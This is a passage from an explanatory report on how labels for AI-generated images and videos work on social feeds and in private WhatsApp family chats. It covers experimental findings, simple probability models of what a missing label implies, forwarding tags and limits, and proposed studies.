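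People tended to judge claims by whether the picture had a label, instead of thinking harder about every post or just the labelled ones, two possibilities the researchers had considered. The labels therefore affected the four kinds of post differently.

| Claim | Picture | Change in the share of people who believed the claim when the feed had labels |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-made | Down 3 points |
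| True | AI-made | Down about 5 points |
| False | Real photograph | Up about 3 points |
| True | Real photograph | No clear change |

The first figure comes from the published percentages. The other two are rough calculations from the coefficients of the published statistical model.

On these figures, labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images about as much as they increased belief in false claims with real photographs. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, but were no less confident in their answers. On a measure where 0 means guessing, their score fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

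Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for the increased belief in false claims with real photographs. People may have thought that the platform labelled everything false, or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older tricks. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A platform could correct the misunderstanding by explaining what its labels mean, but that might not help people much if their attention is on AI.

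The survey had equal numbers of all four kinds of post, unlike a real feed. Few news organisations use realistic AI images to illustrate true stories, so the loss of belief in true claims probably matters less in practice. But people often pass off old photographs as new ones. If someone posts a genuine picture of a 2012 flood as today's, it correctly has no AI label, but the lack of a label may still make the post more convincing. Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment had no posts like this, which is one reason its results look better for labels.

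### What a missing label should tell a viewer

How much a missing label should reassure someone can be calculated. Let *s* be the share of posts that are synthetic and *c* the share of synthetic posts with a label, and suppose that the platform never labels real content by mistake. Then s(1 − c) of all posts are synthetic but unlabelled, and 1 − sc of all posts have no label. Dividing the first by the second gives

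P(synthetic, if there is no label) = s(1 − c) / (1 − sc)

If one post in five is synthetic, the results are:

| Share of synthetic posts with a label | Chance that an unlabelled post is synthetic |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 14% | 18% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 67% | 8% |
| 90% | 2% |

The 14% and 67% rows use the lowest and highest rates in Indicator's March audit. Even on the platforms with the highest rate, about one unlabelled post in 13 would be synthetic, and on Instagram viewers could infer almost nothing from a missing label. In a family chat, where *c* is close to zero for clips saved from public platforms, viewers should be as suspicious as if labels did not exist. Occasional false labels hardly change these results. If the platform also labelled 3% of real posts by mistake, the table's last figure would rise only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

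*c* should count only the labels that viewers can see. *Drowning in AI Slop* notes that Instagram, like YouTube, puts some labels only in the post's description. A platform could truthfully report that it labels 67% of synthetic posts while its users see labels on far fewer.

When labels cover more of the synthetic posts, viewers have more reason to trust unlabelled ones, which helps anyone who removes a label. At 30% coverage, a careful viewer should think there is a 15% chance that an unlabelled flood video is synthetic. At 90%, she should put the chance at about 2%, so a fake that has lost its label will seem much more credible to her. Wider coverage is still better for viewers overall, because the number of unlabelled synthetic posts per 1,000 posts falls from 140 to 20. But it also gives people who want to deceive a stronger reason to keep labels off their clips.

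### Why coverage of deceptive posts matters most

Most synthetic posts are harmless, so a platform can label nearly all synthetic posts and still miss the deceptive ones. Suppose that of 1,000 posts, 800 are real, 190 are harmless synthetic posts and 10 are deceptive synthetic posts. One platform labels almost all the harmless synthetic posts but only one of the deceptive ones, because the makers of the other nine used tools that leave no mark. Another platform labels far fewer posts, including nine of the 10 deceptive ones.

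| | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless synthetic posts with a label | 179 of 190 | 51 of 190 |
| Deceptive posts with a label | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All synthetic posts with a label | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that an unlabelled post is synthetic | 2.4% | 15% |
| Chance that an unlabelled post is deceptive | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The first platform would do far better in an audit, but an unlabelled post there is about ten times as likely to be deceptive as one on the second. It is even slightly more likely to be deceptive than a post picked at random, which has a 1% chance, so people would be wrong to trust a post there more because it has no label.

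In general, a missing label changes the chance that a post is deceptive by a factor of

(1 − share of deceptive posts with a label) / (1 − share of all posts with a label)

A missing label is reassuring only if deceptive posts get labels more often than posts in general. On the first platform, 10% of deceptive posts have a label, compared with 18% of all posts, so an unlabelled post is slightly more likely to be deceptive than the average post.

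Real platforms also seem to do worse on the posts that matter. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The platforms labelled 61% of the auditors' own uploads, which contained standard signals that AI had made them, but only 33% of deepfakes that experts had identified in areas of serious risk to society. The samples aren't strictly comparable, since many of the deepfakes may never have contained a signal for the platform to read. Either way, most of these deepfakes reached viewers without a platform label.

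### Labelling authentic media too

If some real posts had a label as well, people could no longer assume that everything unlabelled was real. Pennycook and colleagues tested this with fact-checks in their second experiment, where a further group saw three-quarters of the false headlines stamped "FALSE" and three-quarters of the true ones stamped "TRUE". The implied truth effect reversed slightly, with people willing to share 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% in the control group. The share of people who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38% to 16%.

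But true headlines without a stamp lost out too. People would consider sharing 35% of them, compared with about 40% in the control group. The same thing could happen to real photographs if only some of them had an authenticity label. Let *v* be the share of real posts with such a label. For a post with neither kind of label,

P(synthetic) = s(1 − c) / [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − v)]

Suppose one post in five is synthetic and 30% of synthetic posts have an AI label. If no real posts have a label showing where they came from, an unlabelled post has a 15% chance of being synthetic. If 30% of real posts have one, the chance is 20%, the same as for any post, so viewers learn nothing from a missing label. If 90% do, the chance is 64%, and a genuine flood video from someone whose cheap phone doesn't support Content Credentials would look more likely to be fake than real.

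Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention that YouTube already shows the notice "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when the video's credentials confirm it. The notice's effect on belief in other videos is unclear. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that researchers test a "Human-made" label, but did not test one. Mitrevska and colleagues' study included "Made by a human" labels, but half of the study's labels were false, so it can't show what accurate ones would do. In interviews before LeeYouk built the prototype feed, people worried that "human-made" was too vague and that creators would use it strategically.

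The good result with "TRUE" stamps may not carry over to camera labels. "TRUE" means that a fact-checker has verified the claim, whereas "Captured with a camera" describes only the picture. The camera label would be accurate on the 2012 flood footage reposted as today's, and it could make the false caption more convincing than it would be with no label. People already believed this kind of post more often when Höltervennhoff and colleagues added AI labels to the feed.

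### Telling viewers what the platform doesn't know

Platforms could instead write "Origin unknown" on every post for which they have no reliable information. This would give people the correct conclusion, and it wouldn't make real photographs without credentials look worse than fakes without them. Pennycook, Pawelczyk, Höltervennhoff and their colleagues did not test such a label. Its main weakness is probably that people would soon stop noticing it, because with 30% coverage and no authenticity labels it would appear on 940 of every 1,000 posts. Some might also read it as an accusation. When Gong and colleagues tested the label "Suspected AI, please verify", people became more inclined to avoid the video, although that wording expresses much more suspicion.

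A platform could also tell users once, in plain language, that it misses many synthetic posts. The closest test so far is again the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. They told participants that fact-checkers had checked only 75% of the headlines and that unchecked ones would have no stamp. The implied truth effect appeared anyway, and 38% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps said fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines.

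This doesn't prove that such notices are useless, because everyone received the information and the effect might have been larger without it. It was also sensible to trust unstamped headlines more, since a missing warning is meaningful evidence when the checking rate is 75%. Of the 20 unstamped headlines each person saw, 16 were true, compared with half of all the headlines.

A better way to test AI labels would be to tell one group that the platform labels 30% of synthetic posts and another that it labels 90%, then show both groups the same feed. If people use this information well, the first group should trust unlabelled posts noticeably less than the second. If both groups trust them equally, telling people the labelling rate isn't working.

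Even if people use the number, a platform would have to choose which number to publish. The average is easier to measure and usually more flattering, but viewers need to know how many deceptive posts get a label. The platform can't count deceptive posts it hasn't detected, so it would have to estimate that figure, for example by having experts search a random sample of posts for fakes.

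## What happens when a trusted contact forwards the content?

Suppose the uncle's niece sends him the flood video. Her name is above the message, and nothing on the screen shows who made the video. A dozen relatives may see it, but no stranger can point out that it is fake, as X users did in a community note on the video of sharks in a Jamaican hotel pool. If the video lost its TikTok label when she forwarded it, the family will see no warning unless one of them questions it.

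Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* that messaging apps organise content by sender or group, so users focus on one person or group at a time instead of scrolling past posts from many strangers in a feed. The uncle may therefore watch the video more closely than he would on TikTok, but he will also be thinking about his niece and what she will think of his reply.

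### How much AI content private chats contain

Researchers get WhatsApp messages mainly by joining public groups, which anyone with a link can enter, or by asking people to donate messages from their own phones. Public groups are easier to study, but they don't represent family chats well because many of their members are strangers who joined for politics or news. Donated messages can come from family groups, but only from people willing to share them.

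The best recent figure comes from *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*. Chauchard and Garimella (2026) estimate that about 1.1% of the images WhatsApp users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated around the 2024 general election were AI-generated. This is a lower bound. Most of the AI images were harmless, such as greetings, pictures of gods and patriotic art.

An earlier study, Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, found even less AI-generated content. Of more than 2,000 viral items from August to October 2023, fewer than a dozen were made by AI, or at most 0.6%. A few of these were deceptive, including pictures of a supposed new railway station in Ayodhya. The two figures don't show a trend, because the earlier study counted only viral items and relied on a convenience sample of about 400 people.

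*Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, by Nemani and Garimella, describes a donation drive in Uttar Pradesh that collected over 5.5 million messages from 4,818 groups from April to September 2024, or about 1,140 per group. If a third of those messages were images and AI made 1.1% of them, the average group received roughly four AI images in five months. At that rate, relatives would have little chance to get used to a label.

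But these messages are more than two years old, and AI images and videos have become much easier to make since then. Agência Brasil (2026) reports that a Brazilian observatory found more than three times as many AI-made fakes in 2025 as in 2024. Over the same period, the share of misinformation spread on WhatsApp fell from almost 90% to 46%, so the number of fakes in family chats may have grown more slowly than the total. A count of known fakes also can't show what share of a family's messages are synthetic.

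Donated data miss some of the most private conversations too. For *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025) collected viral messages from private groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia. To protect privacy, their software left out groups with fewer than six members, so a chat between two parents and their three children would not appear. The donors were also unusual: 31 Hindu men from one Indian village, 74 Indonesian students and 75 Colombians from a list of people interested in taking part in research. Family groups made up 7% to 16% of the groups, depending on the country.

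Misinformation accounted for 26% of the viral messages in India, 30.5% in Indonesia and 10.5% in Colombia, and nearly half of it was video. These percentages apply only to messages that had already spread widely, so the sample would not include a fake video sent once to a few relatives.

### How the sender becomes the source

A forwarded WhatsApp message doesn't show who created it. Tandoc, Rosenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Moving Forward Against Misinformation or Stepping Back?*, contrast this with Facebook, where a shared post names the original page, and with the Chinese app WeChat, where a forwarded chat history lists the original senders. A man whose niece forwards him a flood video on WhatsApp may know that she didn't film it. But hers is the only name he has, so he may ask himself whether she is the sort of person who would send him rubbish.

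Her honesty tells him very little about the video unless she checks what she sends. Bayes' rule shows how much her choice to forward it should count:

odds that the video is genuine, after she sends it = odds before × P(she forwards it, if genuine) / P(she forwards it, if fake)

A video forwarded by a trusted contact is more likely to be genuine only if she forwards a larger share of genuine videos than of fakes. If she forwards everything she receives, the chance that a video is genuine doesn't change. If she spots and drops half the fakes but forwards everything else, a 50% chance rises to 67%. But people like to send each other surprising things, and fakes are often more surprising than real footage. If she forwards 10% of genuine videos and 20% of fakes, the chance falls from 50% to 33%. She is equally honest in all three cases, so the recipient could trust her completely and still be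 wrong to trust the video.

Several experiments have tried to separate the influence of the person who shares an item from that of the organisation that produced it. In one, Sterrett and colleagues (2019) showed Americans a news article that a public figure had supposedly shared on social media. Participants' trust in the article depended more on whether they trusted that figure than on whether the article came from a well-known news organisation or an invented one. The study tested public figures rather than friends or relatives, but the result suggests that people use the sharer as a guide to the content.

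However, Van der Meer and Jin (2020) found that people were more likely to believe public health messages from established news organisations than from friends. That seems sensible, since a friend usually knows less about a disease than a health reporter does. But people might believe a niece over a news organisation if she sends a video of a flooded street nearby where she lives, because she might have seen the flooding herself.

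Two experiments used imitation WhatsApp messages. Munger and colleagues (2024) showed people in Colombia and Mexico false news stories with or without a link to the outlet that had published them. With the link, people found the stories more believable and said they would be more likely to read and share them. In Hong Kong, Tsang (2021) varied the source of a story about police and protesters. The source made no difference overall, but people on one side of the dispute judged the story differently when it came from an outlet on the other side.

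### A false BBC logo

In 2018 a video spread on WhatsApp that appeared to show a BBC newsreader announcing a nuclear war between Russia and NATO. An actor played the newsreader, and a company had posted the video on YouTube to see how its clients would react to a disaster. The original had a disclaimer calling it a "fictional dramatization", but the copies on WhatsApp had the BBC logo and no disclaimer. The BBC had to issue a clarification. The same video spread again four years later, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

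No AI was involved, but a synthetic video could easily spread the same way. A logo that is part of the picture survives forwarding, so the uncle could see his niece's name and the BBC's logo, both reasons to believe the video, and no sign that it was synthetic.

Vaccari and colleagues tested how much more believable a false logo makes a message. In May and June 2023, they showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users one mock chat each. It began "Came across this just now. Worth thinking about." and continued with a true or false claim about climate change or voter identification. Half the participants also saw the BBC News logo and a link to the BBC's website. Everyone had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, then rated the message from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

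| Message | Average rating with the BBC logo | Average rating with no source |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| False | 1.89 | 1.65 |

The logo raised the average rating across all messages from 1.75 to 1.95, and the increase was about as large for false messages as for true ones. False messages with the logo scored about the same as true messages without it. Participants who saw the logo were also more likely to say they would stay silent and less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information, which is one of the few checks a private chat has.

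These effects were small. The logo explained 1% or less of the variation in each answer, and it did not clearly change whether people said they would share the message. The BBC is unusually trusted in Britain, so a less trusted broadcaster's logo might have a smaller effect.

The experiment is weaker evidence about trusted senders than its setting suggests. The researchers asked each participant to imagine that the message came from a family member, a friend or an acquaintance, and varied whether the chat was private, a small group or a large one. The logo's effect did not depend on either. But the researchers blurred the sender's name and picture, and imagining an unnamed relative is very different from hearing from one's own mother. The article also doesn't report how much more people believed a message from a relative than one from an acquaintance, which is the most important comparison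 for forwarded AI content.

### WhatsApp's forwarding tags

The forwarding tag, which tells recipients that the sender did not write the message, is the nearest thing to an AI label that people already see in private chats. WhatsApp introduced it in July 2018, after false rumours about child kidnappers spread on the app and mobs in India killed several men.

WhatsApp has two tags for forwarded messages. "Forwarded", with a single arrow, means the sender passed on a message from someone else. "Forwarded many times", with a double arrow, means the message has passed through a long chain of people. Garimella and colleagues define this as five or more people from the original sender, while *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) defines it as more than five forwards.

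The tags measure the length of the forwarding chain, not how many people have seen the message. If someone makes a video and sends it to five groups of 100 people, it reaches 500 people without any tag. The first forwarded copies then have the single arrow. But a video that passes from one relative to the next can get the double arrow after reaching only half a dozen people.

WhatsApp can add either tag without reading the message, so the tags work with encryption but appear only when people use the forward button. When the niece saves the flood video from TikTok and sends it to the family, WhatsApp treats her as the original sender, and the uncle sees neither an AI label nor a forwarding tag. Copying and pasting text into a new message also avoids the tag.

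The double-arrow tag is fairly rare. In the donation drive that Nemani and Garimella describe, about 1% of messages had it, or roughly 12 per group in five months. If people don't know what the tag means, constant repetition isn't the reason.

### Whether the tags make people sceptical

Tandoc and colleagues tested the tag on 266 WhatsApp users in Singapore. Each person saw screenshots of two messages, either both supportive of homosexuality or both opposed to it. One message had the tag and the other didn't, and people rated each message's credibility on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 3.27 with the tag and 3.47 without it, a difference of a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. The tag lowered ratings by about the same amount whether or not people agreed with the message.

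This is encouraging because a one-word grey tag made people slightly more careful even on a subject they already had strong views about. But participants saw the two screenshots in the same session, which may have made the tag easier to notice than it is in a busy chat. The messages also didn't come from anyone they knew. People who are fond of the sender might ignore the tag, or might excuse the sender because of it while still believing the message.

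The researchers also held interviews and focus groups with 65 people, who understood the tag in different ways. Some read it as WhatsApp intended, as a sign that the message came from somewhere else and might need checking. Others thought it meant nobody had altered the message. One student said that a professor's instructions, for example, seemed more trustworthy when a research assistant forwarded them, because the assistant couldn't have edited them.

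That reading is reasonable for instructions at work but dangerous for a fake video, since forwarding leaves a false message as intact as a true one. One participant went further and said the double arrow meant a message was "more reliable", because more people had passed it on. Someone who reasons this way would trust a fake more as it spread.

Many of the other interpretations were about the sender. Some people found forwarded messages insincere because the sender hadn't made the effort to write anything, but an older woman was "always very happy" that people had thought of her. A few participants noticed the tag only when the researchers mentioned it.

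### What 2,000 British adults thought the tags meant

Interviews can show which misreadings exist but not how common they are. *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024), from Loughborough University's Everyday Misinformation Project, reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people in Britain. Respondents were asked what the two tags indicate a message might contain.

Meta, WhatsApp's owner, intends the app's tags on forwarded messages to signal that the original source is unknown and the message may be inaccurate. About half of messaging app users didn't remember seeing the tags, didn't know what they meant or weren't sure, and only about 10% understood them as Meta intends. The most common misreading was that the tags mark viral entertainment, such as jokes and funny videos. About another 10% thought they marked content as accurate, trustworthy, useful or relevant.

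The forwarding tags fall far short of the American standard for safety symbols, which sets an 85% pass mark and a 5% limit on dangerous mistakes, although the survey wasn't a formal test of that kind. The survey's question was also slightly unfair to the tags, because it asked what a message contained, while "forwarded" describes how the message arrived. Someone who understood the word perfectly might still have had no good answer.

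Younger people were more likely to misinterpret the tags, while older people and those with less formal education were less likely to be familiar with them or know how to read them. These problems need different remedies, because someone who thinks the double arrow means "popular joke" has to unlearn that meaning and someone who has never noticed the arrow does not.

The most frequent users were less likely to think the tags meant a message was trustworthy, but they still tended to associate them with jokes and popular content. People who often took part in large groups were more likely to misread the tags. So were people who placed a lot of trust in what they saw on messaging apps, even though they have the most to gain from a warning.

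Few people in the survey understood the tag, yet it made messages less credible in the Singapore experiment. Both results could be right. A person may give less weight to a forwarded message because it feels impersonal, without thinking that it might be false. Some of the Singapore participants said they gave forwarded messages lower priority because an important message would have come from the sender directly.

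People could easily misread an AI label in a private chat in the same way. Like "Forwarded", "AI-generated" describes a process without explaining why it matters. If most of the labelled pictures in a family group are birthday greetings and images of gods, relatives may learn that the label means "pretty picture" and apply that meaning to the first labelled picture of a flood. The Everyday Misinformation Project advises designers not to rely on description alone, and to make warnings state clearly that a message may contain misinformation. Such a warning would often be wrong for AI content, because images such as synthetic birthday cards don't misinform anyone.

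### Why relatives stay silent

Even if the uncle suspects that the flood video is fake, he may not tell his niece. Garimella and colleagues identified 275 false items in the donated groups and found that members had actively corrected one or two at most. Independent fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the 275, so a relative could have checked about a third of them with a search.

The true number of corrections is probably higher. The people who classified each item saw only the ten messages on either side of it, so they would have missed a correction that came later in a busy group. They would also have missed private corrections, such as a nephew phoning his aunt to avoid embarrassing her in front of the group. But a private call corrects only the aunt, and the rest of the group may go on believing the video.

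People who avoid conflict in family chats may also avoid telling a grandmother that the video she shared is fake. Correio Braziliense (2025) reports a Brazilian survey in which about half of users said they avoided politics in the family group to escape arguments, and 52% said they were increasingly careful about what they said there. The survey also found that 65% of Brazilians avoided sharing content that might attack other people's values.

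Speaking up can be unpleasant. A man in India told DW that family fights over WhatsApp messages had begun to affect him mentally and that he felt angry almost every day. Some of the messages ended with "forwarded as received", and he asked why people would pass on information they didn't fully trust. The phrase is a forwarding label that users write themselves, and it lets them send a claim without taking responsibility for it.

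Not everyone stays silent in these groups. Vaccari and colleagues cite Kligler-Vilenchik (2021), who found that mixing everyday chat with political talk can make people more willing to speak out. Their own participants averaged 2.2 on a five-point scale for staying silent, where 2 meant "possibly", so many of them were at least open to replying. But they were no more likely to say they would challenge a false message than a true one.

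### When a label sounds like an accusation

A label could make it easier or harder for relatives to speak up. Suppose WhatsApp put "AI-generated" under the flood video after the niece sent it. If she knew the video was synthetic and meant it as a joke, the label would spoil the joke. If she believed it, everyone in the family could see that she had been fooled. Relatives might also conclude that she was trying to fool them, but the label wouldn't support that conclusion.

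Tandoc and colleagues found that some people took the forwarding tag as a sign that the sender was lazy or insincere. They suggest studying whether someone whose messages often have the tag gradually loses credibility. AI labels could damage a sender's credibility more, because sending a fake looks more foolish than failing to write one's own message. A grandfather whose every third message has an AI label might stop posting or learn to crop the label out.

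But the interviews also contain good evidence for the other side. One participant said the forwarding tag made it "less awkward" to tell someone that a message was false, because the sender hadn't written it. The uncle can correct the video without criticising his niece if everyone knows she didn't make it. An AI label would help most with this if it also separated the sender from the content, for example "AI made this video. The sender may not know." Nobody seems to have tested wording like this, and it would sound odd if the niece had made the video herself.

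A label could also matter in a group even if very few people acted on it. If each of *n* members has the same chance *q* of speaking up, and they decide independently, then

P(at least one person speaks up) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the label gives each of 11 relatives a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 43%, and all 11 can read the correction. In a one-to-one chat, the chance stays at 5%. This calculation is too optimistic because relatives don't decide independently. Each may wait for someone else to speak, and an angry reply to the first correction may discourage another. Still, it shows why a label that looks useless when researchers test people one at a time could be worth having in a group.

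### When a relative passes on the warning

Trust between relatives can also help a correction spread. *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Pasquetto et al., 2022) found that people were more willing to re-share a correction when it came from someone close to them, such as a relative or good friend. The niece might ignore a fact-checker she has never heard of but listen to her uncle, then forward his message to the other groups where she posted the video.

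A relative can also do things that a label cannot. The uncle can choose a tactful moment to explain, in the family's own language, that a computer can invent a whole street, and he can answer questions. If he lives near the street in the video, he can check the scene himself. An older relative who has never noticed a grey tag on a message may find this conversation much more useful than any change to the tag's design.

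Corrections are rare, however. Suppose false videos reach 1,000 family groups, and relatives correct them in 1% of those groups. Even if trust doubles the number of people who pass on each correction, there are only ten corrections to pass on. Raising the share of groups with a correction to 5% would help more than doubling the re-sharing of each one. An AI label might raise that share because the uncle could point to it instead of relying on his own opinion that the water looks wrong.

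His confidence could also be misplaced, and a strong tie makes a warning more influential whether or not it is correct. If he takes an AI label on a cheerful illustration as proof that the news beneath it is false, his relatives may believe him because they trust him. A relative who declares a genuine, unlabeled video of a flood to be AI may be just as persuasive.

### A test with real relatives

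None of the main experiments on AI labels tested a label on something that a participant's own relative or friend had sent. Wittenberg, Gamage, Pawelczyk, Höltervennhoff and their colleagues all showed people posts in a survey. Vaccari and colleagues came closer to a family chat, but they used imaginary contacts and messages without AI labels. Estimates of how well labels work in family groups are therefore guesses based on studies of feeds and forwarding tags.

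An inexpensive first step would be to base the imaginary sender on a real person. Some participants could enter the first name of a relative who often sends them videos, and others the name of someone they barely know. The survey could then show a video in a chat with that name at the top, with an AI label for half of each group. This would still be a survey, but participants would have a particular person in mind.

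A better study would use real messages. Researchers could recruit pairs of people who already chat on WhatsApp, some close relatives and others acquaintances. Everyone would agree in advance that they might receive something made up during the next two months. One member of each pair would send the other a synthetic video about something harmless, such as a local fountain turning pink. In half the pairs, the video would have "AI-generated" written in the picture, since researchers can't add a label to WhatsApp. A control group would receive no video.

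A day or two later, the researchers would survey everyone about local news and ask whether the fountain had turned pink. They would also ask the recipients who they thought had made the video, whether they had noticed a label, and how much they trusted the sender. The pairs could agree to report whether the recipients had replied or forwarded the video too. At the end, the researchers would tell everyone which video was fake.

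The key result would be whether the label works differently for relatives:

T = (fall in belief caused by the label when a relative sends the video) − (fall in belief caused by the label when an acquaintance sends it)

People's trust in a relative may weaken the label on a video the relative forwards. If the label works about as well as it does on a stranger's post, experiments with strangers' posts are a better guide to family chats than they seem. The label could also work better on a relative's video, since people may pay closer attention to a video from someone they care about.

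Measuring T would take a very large study. Suppose the label lowers belief by 0.25 standard deviations when an acquaintance sends the video and by half as much when a relative sends it. The first figure is about the size of the effect in the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues. Researchers would need about 500 recipients for an 80% chance of detecting the label's effect when an acquaintance sends the video, and about 8,000 for the same chance of detecting the difference between acquaintances and relatives. Sending each person several videos would reduce that number, but people would soon become suspicious of all of them.

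Asking permission creates a similar problem, because people who know a fake may be coming will look harder for one. Vaccari and colleagues think experiments inside messaging apps might be feasible in some groups, with ethical safeguards, but are impossible in one-to-one chats. One-to-one experiments might be possible, though, if both people agreed to take part. The researchers would still have to ask a niece, for example, to deceive her uncle, and some families would reasonably refuse. Those who agreed might be unusually relaxed about being fooled, so the study could underestimate how much an AI label embarrasses the sender.

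## Which measures could make up for what labels cannot do?

Safety engineers generally treat warnings as a last resort. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) describes the hierarchy of hazard control, under which designers should first try to remove a hazard, then guard people against it, and only then warn them.

A hair spray maker can remove a hazard by replacing a flammable propellant with one that doesn't burn. Guards keep people away from a hazard that remains. Some guards are physical, such as gloves, and others are procedural, meaning the task itself prevents contact. For example, some punch presses work only if the operator presses two switches at once, one with each hand, which keeps fingers out from under the piston. Warnings are the last resort because people may not see, understand or act on them, and AI labels fail for the same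 reasons.

Measures against synthetic media fit the hierarchy roughly like this:

| Measure | Place in the hierarchy | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools that refuse to make realistic fake disasters | Removes the hazard | Nothing |
| Limits on forwarding | Guard | Nothing, unless they look for a way round |
| Prompts before forwarding | Between a guard and a warning | A moment's thought from the sender |
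| Tip lines | Warning on request | Suspicion, and the effort to ask |
| Training and advance corrections | Level with warnings | Attention beforehand, and memory |
| Mandatory testing of labels | Improves a warning | Noticing and understanding the label |

Laughery and Wogalter rank training with warnings because both mostly try to inform people and influence what they do.

The analogy is weakest for the measure at the top of the table. Hot oil burns anyone it touches, but a synthetic flood video can be a joke in one chat and a danger in another. A tool that blocked such videos would also block film-makers, satirists and people who train rescue workers, which would severely limit free expression. Anyone determined to deceive would switch to another tool, perhaps one that adds no watermark or metadata. Removing one hazard can also increase another in product design. Laughery and Wogalter point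 out that banning the propellants that damaged the ozone layer made hair spray more hazardous to the people using it.

The order of the hierarchy isn't always right either. Jensen, in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, argues that the standard lists sort safety strategies by type, and that it is wrong to assume the types run from most to least effective. A forwarding limit that people can easily avoid may achieve less than a good school course, even though guards rank above training. Measures can also be used together, just as a power station needs both a fence and a sign on the fence.

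### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp originally let people forward a message to as many as 256 chats at once. According to its post *More changes to forwarding* (2018, later updated), the company began testing a lower limit in July 2018 and set a worldwide limit of five chats in January 2019. In April 2020, it limited forwarding of messages with the double-arrow tag "Forwarded many times" to one chat at a time.

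WhatsApp can limit forwarding even though it encrypts messages. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that each message contains a hidden counter, which goes up whenever someone forwards it. The counter doesn't record who created or forwarded the message, so the limits reduce privacy very little.

WhatsApp reported that its earlier limits reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. After the 2020 change, the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70% in about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). These are the company's own figures, and they include jokes and prayers as well as falsehoods. They may also overstate the drop, because someone who saves a video and sends it as a new message resets the counter.

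The main simulation of these limits is now several years old. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) collected messages from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They mapped which groups shared members, then modelled the spread of a false message as an infection. Each recipient had a certain chance of forwarding it, to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups.

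Lower limits slowed the message down but did not stop one that people were very keen to share. The paper puts the slowdown at about tenfold in one passage and up to a hundredfold in another. Even a tenfold slowdown could be valuable, because 80% of the images that appeared in more than one group disappeared within two days. If a fake spreads slowly enough, people may lose interest before most of them have seen it.

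A simple formula shows why the same limit can work in family chats and fail in public groups. Let *k* be the number of chats each forwarder sends a video to, *m* the number of new people who see it in each chat, and *p* the share of those people who forward it in turn. Each forwarder then produces, on average,

R = k × m × p

new forwarders. The video keeps spreading if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose 5% of viewers forward it. In family groups with ten new viewers each, R is 2.5 if everyone forwards to five chats and 0.5 if they can forward to only one. In public groups with 200 new viewers each, R is 10 even with the one-chat limit.

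*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and found that users could easily get round WhatsApp's forwarding limits. When WhatsApp had tagged a picture or video as "Forwarded many times", 59% of the duplicates the study found lacked the tag. The one-chat limit presumably didn't apply to those copies either. *From Fake News to Real Protests* (Kansaon, Melo and colleagues) still describes WhatsApp as a focal point for coordinated disinformation in Brazil years after the limits began.

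For the family in Kingston, the forwarding limits mostly affect whether the niece receives the flood video on WhatsApp. They have no effect if she finds it on TikTok, and they don't stop her from sending it to one family group.

Forwarding limits also slow down true messages. WhatsApp acknowledges that people forward plenty of helpful information, and the limits apply to a genuine evacuation notice as well as a fake one. Politicians who rely on forwarded messages have also objected. Meta's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* reports that some Brazilian politicians promised to fight to raise the limit to 200 people when the company was testing a limit of 20.

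A narrower measure would restrict only known fakes. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) proposes labelling images that fact-checkers have already debunked or restricting their forwarding. The phone could compare a digital fingerprint of each picture with a list of debunked ones, so WhatsApp would not have to see any messages. But the list would always lag behind the newest fakes, and whoever controlled it could decide what millions of people may forward. A government that wanted to suppress footage of a protest, for example, would want it added to the list.

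### Prompts before forwarding

An app can interrupt a forward without blocking it, for example by asking the niece whether she knows where the video came from. She has to respond before she can send it, so she is much less likely to miss the question than a small grey label.

The evidence that such prompts change what people share is moderately encouraging. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), people who had chosen to repost disinformation then saw one of three kinds of prompt. The proportion who still chose to share was 66.3% after a prompt meant to distract them, 69.8% after a prompt to consider another perspective, and 77.9% after the existing kind of prompt. All three reductions were statistically significant.

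Everyone in this comparison had just decided to share, so some may have changed their minds because they had to decide twice. Participants also only said whether they would repost on social media. No published field test seems to have measured the effect of such prompts inside a messaging app.

Even a prompt with a modest effect could matter if it appeared every time someone went to forward a video. If 70% of those people still forwarded it, a video's R would fall from 1.3 to about 0.9, and the video would gradually die out. This assumes the prompt keeps working, and research on habituation gives some reason to doubt that. But most people forward far fewer videos than they watch, so they would see a prompt less often than a label on every synthetic clip.

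A prompt also avoids some of the embarrassment of a label in a family chat. Only the niece sees the prompt, and if she decides not to send the video, no one finds out that it nearly fooled her.

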